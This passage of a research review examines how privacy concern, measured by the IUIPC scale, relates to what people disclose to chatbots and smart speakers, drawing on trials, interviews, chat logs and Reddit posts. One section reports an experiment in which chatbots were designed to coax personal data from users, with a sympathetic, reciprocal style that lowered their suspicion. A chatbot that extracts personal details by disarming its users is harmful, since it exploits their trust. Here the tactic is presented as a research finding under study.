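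People were also much more likely to disclose personal data when asked in conversation than when given a form. Zhan and colleagues found that 24 percent disclosed something on a form that offered a more personalised chat in return for personal data. Over 90 percent did so with the chatbots that collected information. The IUIPC's causal model was built around requests that are much more like the form.

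Zhan and colleagues call the reciprocal approach the most effective, although it drew less information than the direct and user-benefit approaches. They argue that it raised less suspicion and got better answers. People found the direct and user-benefit chatbots riskier, complained that the questions were irrelevant, and more often reported giving false or incomplete answers. The researchers could check some of these reports against details participants had already given to the recruitment website. Of the 40 people they caught giving false details, 33 had talked to the direct or user-benefit chatbot. People trusted the reciprocal chatbot about as much as the benign one.

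The effect of a sympathetic manner fits with earlier experiments described in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots. In those experiments, people had fewer privacy concerns about a more humanlike chatbot and were more willing to disclose personal information to it. If a survey found little concern among users of such a chatbot, the result would therefore reflect the chatbot's design as much as the users' attitudes.

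The false answers also complicate the idea that concern leads people to share less, because a worried user can answer every question and lie. In a separate part of his dissertation, Brown developed a scale of people's interest in protecting their privacy and compared it with privacy concern. Interest better predicted whether people disclosed less, while concern better predicted whether they misrepresented their identity. If that holds for chatbots, measuring only how much people type will miss part of the effect of concern.

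### IUIPC scores in the elicitation trial

Zhan and colleagues gave all participants the IUIPC-8 after the conversation, but used it only to check that the groups had similar levels of privacy concern. The groups were similar, with an overall average score of 4.16. The paper reports no test of whether people with higher scores disclosed less.

An average of 4.16 would be surprisingly low on a seven-point scale, because Groß's British samples, recruited on the same website, averaged about 6. But most of the other questions in the trial had five possible answers. If the IUIPC-8 did too, 4.16 would correspond to about 5.7 on a seven-point scale, close to the averages in Groß's samples. The choice of scale wouldn't affect the comparison between groups.

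Some participants had just talked to a chatbot that one person said felt like an interrogation. They rated that chatbot as riskier, but scored no higher on the IUIPC-8 than people who had had a pleasant chat. We would expect this from a measure of a lasting trait.

### A warning before the message is sent

Design can also make people share less. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students work with a copy of ChatGPT. The students summarised emails, searched contracts and drafted messages, using documents containing invented personal details. In a second session one to four days later, a panel appeared when a student tried to send a message containing names, addresses, social security numbers or similar details. It offered to remove each detail, replace it with a false one or make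 it vaguer, and had shortcuts to ChatGPT's settings for memory and model training.

In the first session, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and none touched the settings. With the panel, eight students disguised at least some of the flagged details. Four also began to leave out details before pressing send. Only one student looked for sensitive details that the panel didn't flag, such as bank account numbers, though four others noticed some or knew there might be more.

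Four of the ten students opted out of model training when the panel showed them the setting, compared with 7 percent of users in the British survey by Malki and colleagues. A fifth student meant to opt out but changed her mind after reading the setting's description, which was consistent with ChatGPT's own and emphasised the benefits of sharing. One of the four who opted out then stopped disguising details because he trusted OpenAI to keep its promise.

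A change from no students to eight out of ten is too large to put down to chance, but the panel may not be the only cause. Students always saw it in the second session, after practising similar tasks. They were also sharing their screens with a researcher, and a panel about privacy strongly hints at what the researcher hopes to see. The details weren't their own, which could have made them careless or unusually willing to experiment. Hadi Nezhad and colleagues did not report the IUIPC or any other measure of concern, so the study can't show whether worried students used the panel more.

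The students' reasons for disguising a detail or leaving it in were mostly practical. They kept names when the chatbot needed them to tell people apart, and removed birth dates that had nothing to do with the task. Several students protected a detail because it took only a click, and one said he wouldn't normally bother.

### Does design matter more than prior concern?

In the elicitation trial, the chatbot's approach accounted for about 43 percent of the variation in disclosure, while in the experiment by Weiss and colleagues, the IUIPC accounted for under 3 percent of the variation in accepted risk. The size of this gap depends partly on how drastic a design change researchers choose to test, and the trial tested a drastic one, comparing a chatbot that asks for personal details with one that hardly ever does. The choice of language model in the same trial accounted for only about 2 percent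 of the variation, roughly as much as the IUIPC did in the other experiment. A product manager choosing between two polite, unobtrusive chatbots might find that users' own attitudes matter just as much as the design.

A fair comparison needs both in one experiment. Zhan and colleagues have nearly all the data required, since they recorded an IUIPC-8 score and a count of disclosures for each of their 502 participants. A sample of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about −0.13. Testing whether worried people resist a sympathetic chatbot better than others do would probably take a larger sample. Measuring concern some weeks before the conversation would also be better, because it would keep the questionnaire and the conversation from influencing each other.

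The experiments with imagined choices are also limited because they measure what people choose once privacy has their attention. Weiss and colleagues showed participants a risk before every choice, and Brown excluded people who hadn't taken in the privacy policy. Weiss and colleagues defend their method by citing research in which answers to such scenarios matched real behaviour well, and that may be true of decisions people know they are making. But most of the students who used the copy of ChatGPT without a panel never turned their attention to privacy. Someone who pastes a contract into a chatbot without thinking about the social security number in it hasn't weighed the risk against the benefit, however concerned she would say she is.

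## Recordings, chat logs and interviews

Smart speaker owners can play back their old requests, so researchers can ask about something a person actually said instead of about online companies in general. In *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users*, Malkin, Deatrick and colleagues (2019) did this with 116 American owners of Amazon and Google speakers. Participants installed a browser extension, which fetched their recordings from the company, picked five at random and asked questions about each. The recordings stayed in the participants' browsers, so the researchers never heard them. This method doesn't depend on a concern score, so it can reveal what a score misses.

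### What owners thought of their own recordings

At the time of the survey in February 2019, both companies kept recordings until the user deleted them. Only 48 percent of the owners knew this. Another 41 percent thought the companies kept recordings temporarily, 4 percent thought they kept none, and the rest weren't sure. More than half had never heard of the web page where they could listen to their recordings, and only about 8 percent had ever deleted one.

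Owners found a week's storage acceptable for 91 percent of the recordings, but a year's storage for only 58 percent. Their objections to other practices varied widely:

| What the company might do with a recording | Share of recordings for which owners found this unacceptable |
|---|---|
| Have a computer program check its quality | 15% |
| Have an employee check its quality | 31% |
| Keep it forever | 47% |
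| Use it for the company's own promotional offers | 49% |
| Use it for other companies' promotional offers | 65% |

Nearly two thirds of the owners wanted the company to delete recordings after a fixed period, and the median period they chose was 28 days. Google's default for its new home assistant is 18 months.

Of the smart speaker owners, 72 percent said they had never had a privacy concern about their speaker, and 78 percent said they would probably turn on a hypothetical automatic deletion feature. Even if a few people didn't answer both questions, close to half of the owners must have given both answers. A low concern score can therefore mean that someone knows what the company keeps and doesn't mind, or that they have never found out. Some of the support for deletion was weak, though, because agreeing to a hypothetical feature takes no effort.

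The main speaker was another member of the household in 32 percent of recordings and a guest in 4 percent, and more than 10 percent of recordings were accidental. Owners mostly thought their own requests were too mundane to need protection. But of those who wanted to delete at least one recording, 14 percent gave a child's voice as a reason and 8 percent gave a guest's. The IUIPC can't measure this concern for other people, because all its items are about the respondent's own data or consumers in general.

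One result supports using a general scale. Fifty-five percent of owners wanted to delete none of their five recordings and 14 percent wanted to delete all of them, so about seven in ten treated every recording alike. We would expect this if a lasting attitude mattered more than what was in the recording. However, many of the recordings were requests for music, the news or a timer, so owners had little reason to treat them differently.

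The sample probably left out the most worried owners. Malkin and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and asked them to install a browser extension, which anyone very protective of their data might refuse to do.

### Why some people don't own a speaker

Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018), in *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, studied 17 users and 17 non-users of smart speakers who lived near an American university in the summer of 2017. For a week, the users kept a diary of when they used the speaker, when they considered using it but didn't, and when it responded by accident. The researchers then interviewed them at home.

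Nine of the non-users saw too little use for a speaker. They rarely mentioned privacy, and when the interviewers raised it, they reacted much as the users did, saying they had nothing to hide. The other eight had privacy concerns, and most of them didn't trust the companies to follow their own terms of service.

Surveys that compare the average concern of users and non-users combine non-users who avoid speakers because of privacy worries with those who have no reason to buy one. Suppose the eight worried non-users averaged 6 on a seven-point concern scale and everyone else, including the users, averaged 4. All 17 non-users together would average 4.9, so a survey would report a gap of 0.9 points between users and non-users, although the worried non-users scored 2 points higher than the users. If every privacy concern were removed, the other nine non-users would still have no reason to buy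 a speaker.

The split of eight to nine doesn't represent the wider population, because Lau and colleagues chose only non-users who had considered getting a speaker and excluded anyone whose main reason for not buying one was the price. In the larger American survey by Liao and colleagues, only 7 percent of people without an active phone assistant gave privacy as their main reason for not having one.

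The interviews also suggest why the coefficient for concern shrinks so much in adoption models that control for trust. For most of the eight worried non-users, distrust of Amazon or Google was a large part of the worry. But two of the eight trusted the companies to record only commands and still feared that hackers might listen in.

One worried non-user said she had "no choice in the matter" with her phone, which could already listen to her, but she could avoid adding a speaker. This fits the contrast Liao and colleagues found between smart speakers and phone assistants.

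In their diaries, none of the 17 users reported protecting their privacy. Eleven knew about the mute button, but only two used it, one of them mainly to stop a child from playing with the speaker. Only one user had deleted recordings, but another told interviewers that he looked up anything "inappropriate" on his computer instead of asking the speaker. Diaries and recordings can easily miss this kind of caution, because a request that someone habitually makes elsewhere leaves no trace on the speaker.

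### Resignation as a rival to the privacy calculus

Lau and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 users accepted a loss of privacy in return for convenience, as the privacy calculus predicts. Two of the 11 had once taken great care to protect their data but gave up because avoiding the big companies' services took too much time. Both had considered the risks and judged the convenience worth it, but they were also the most resigned of the 17.

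In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow define digital resignation as the condition of people who want to control what companies know about them but feel they can't. They consider resignation a rational response to surveillance and argue that routine corporate practices encourage it.

Suppose a woman would give up a great deal to keep her life private, but believes Amazon already knows most of it from her shopping. She would then expect refusing a smart speaker to protect very little, so even a small convenience is enough to make her buy one. One could describe this as a privacy calculus in which the added loss of privacy is close to zero. Her purchase doesn't show that she values privacy less than that convenience, because she might refuse the speaker if she thought refusing would protect her privacy.

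The two explanations differ more clearly on how people react to learning what companies do with their data. If people weigh risks against benefits, learning this should generally put them off. But in *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) found that Americans who knew more about how marketers use personal data were more likely to accept a discount in exchange for it. More than half of the people surveyed didn't want to lose control over their information but believed they already had. This supports resignation but doesn't prove it, because people who are comfortable with marketing may also know more about it.

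The IUIPC doesn't measure resignation. Its control items are about whether consumers should have control over their data, and people who have given up on having it can agree as strongly as people who check their settings every week. If concern correlates at −0.30 with disclosure among people who think caution helps, and at zero among equally concerned people who have given up, a sample with half of each will give a correlation of about −0.15. Researchers might conclude that concern has little to do with disclosure, even though the correlation is twice as strong in half the sample. Asking respondents whether they think they can protect their data would help separate the two groups.

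Focus groups suggest that resignation varies between countries, but they can't establish why. In early 2018, Pridmore, Zimmer and colleagues held 11 groups with 65 Americans and six with 36 people in the Netherlands (*Intelligent Personal Assistants and the Intercultural Negotiations of Dataveillance in Platformed Households*, 2019). All the participants were university staff, and the Americans had taken part in the survey that Liao and colleagues analysed. Many Americans were resigned to surveillance or thought their lives too dull to interest anyone. The Dutch participants were warier, and worried that Google would pass their data to other companies or that burglars could hack a speaker to learn when nobody was home.

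Google didn't start selling its speaker in the Netherlands until October 2018, so most of the Dutch participants had never used one at home. Americans may have been just as wary before they got used to the devices. Pridmore and colleagues also discuss resignation together with the belief that one has nothing to hide, although the two attitudes are nearly opposite, since only resigned people mind the loss of privacy. Some Americans did protect themselves. One muted or unplugged his speaker before reading out a credit card number, and another refused to connect smart locks to hers.

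### What ChatGPT users reveal and remove

*"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) combined real ChatGPT conversations with interviews of other users. The conversations came from a public collection of 50,496 chats that people had shared through a browser extension between December 2022 and March 2023, though some may not have expected their chats to become public.

Software flagged about 30,000 of the chats as containing personal details. The researchers sampled 200 of these and confirmed such details in 106. The rest were false alarms, such as the names of celebrities or invented phone numbers. If the same rate held for all the flagged chats, about 31 percent of the collection would contain personal details. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers oversampled the chats with the most detections.

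The chats contained names, email addresses, phone numbers and passport numbers. Some of these details had nothing to do with the task, such as two phone numbers in code that needed fixing. Others were about people other than the user. For example, one user pasted in an email exchange about poor living conditions that included the contact details of the employee handling the complaint. Researchers can't tell from a log whether a user hesitated before pasting something, or whether a name is real.

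The interviews, with 19 people in July and August 2023, help with the first of these problems. Each participant brought at least three conversations to discuss. Fifteen of the 19 had taken some precaution, such as removing names, giving false details or asking only general questions. One woman gave the name of another college instead of her own when asking for career advice.

Nine participants gave resigned reasons for sharing, for example that their data was already on social media or in government databases. Zhang and colleagues' list of who mentioned what shows that seven of these nine had taken precautions, as had eight of the other ten. Four of the nine also said that they accepted the risks in return for the benefits, so the same person can be resigned about some things and weigh up others. These numbers are small and depend on what came up in conversation, but they are a reason not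 to assume that resigned users do nothing to protect their privacy.

Mistaken beliefs also made some people less worried. Eight participants thought OpenAI used their messages only to judge the quality of ChatGPT's answers. One of them couldn't see how a postcode in her prompt could affect a later answer. Fourteen of the 19 participants didn't know they could opt out of model training. At the time, the easier way to opt out also turned off chat history, which several participants were unwilling to lose. The low use of the opt-out in 2023 is therefore poor evidence that people were happy to have their chats used for training. OpenAI has since separated the opt-out from the chat history setting.

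Three participants feared that other people would find out they had used AI, for example to write emails to a professor. The IUIPC has no item on this fear, and someone who has it might not object to OpenAI keeping the chat.

### Posts about privacy on Reddit

People also discuss privacy without a researcher asking them to. Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh (2025), in *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms*, analysed about 2.5 million posts from r/ChatGPT, a large forum on Reddit, from December 2022 to July 2024. They trained a language model on 1,200 posts that they had labelled by hand, and it identified 30,240 posts about security or privacy, or 1.2 percent of the total. A second model sorted these by subject, and a post could have more than one:

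| Subject | Share of security and privacy posts |
|---|---|
| What data the company collects | 43.7% |
| Security of the chatbot and of apps built on it | 28.9% |
| How the company uses or shares data | 22.5% |
| Transparency and control | 11.1% |
| Compliance with privacy law | 9.6% |
| How long the company keeps data | 9.5% |

Collection is the most common subject, which seems to support the IUIPC's emphasis on it. But this category includes employees' worries about giving ChatGPT their employer's code or business plans, and the IUIPC is about personal information. Security is the second most common subject, and the IUIPC has no items on it.

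The 1.2 percent doesn't measure how many people are worried. Most people who post on a forum about ChatGPT want to talk about something else, and some of the posts about privacy dismiss other people's fears. The figure is also sensitive to errors. If the first model had wrongly flagged 1 percent of the unrelated posts, those errors would account for about 25,000 of the 30,240 posts.

Ali and colleagues describe four attitudes among the users: cautious, inquisitive, dismissive and resigned. They don't report how common each one is, so the posts show that some chatbot users are resigned, but not whether resignation is widespread.

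The researchers also tested whether the number of posts on each subject changed after 38 events. Several events had a significant effect:

| Event | What people posted about more |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, January 2023 | Sharing data with third parties |
| A bug that let users see the titles of other people's chats, March 2023 | Collection of personal data, security |
| Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT, late March 2023 | European data protection law |
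| Reports that Samsung employees had leaked company data to ChatGPT, April 2023 | Company secrets |

The subjects of the posts match the events well, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of each effect is harder to determine, because the analysis used seven-week windows and the last three events happened within a few weeks of one another. A rise in posts also doesn't mean that individuals became more worried. People who were already worried may have posted to discuss the news, in which case their IUIPC scores might not have changed.

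### Chat logs without a concern score

None of these studies links a person's score on a standard concern scale to what that person typed or said. Reddit users are anonymous, and Zhang and colleagues interviewed different people from those whose shared chats they analysed.

Two newer studies pair donated chat histories with surveys, but neither survey included the IUIPC-8. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses ChatGPT histories that 1,057 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria donated in February 2026, and its survey recorded only age, gender and country. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated their histories and answered questions about how often they used chatbots, what they used them for, and their demographics. If the scale's eight items were added, a study with 300 people would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation of about −0.16 between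 concern and disclosure, and one with 1,057 people would have the same chance of detecting a correlation of about −0.09.

The donors would still be unusual, because people who are very worried about their data are unlikely to give a researcher every conversation they have had with ChatGPT. Even in Zhang and colleagues' interview study, one eligible person declined to take part rather than share sensitive data. Researchers could at least measure how much less concerned the donors are by giving the questionnaire to everyone they invite, including those who refuse to donate.
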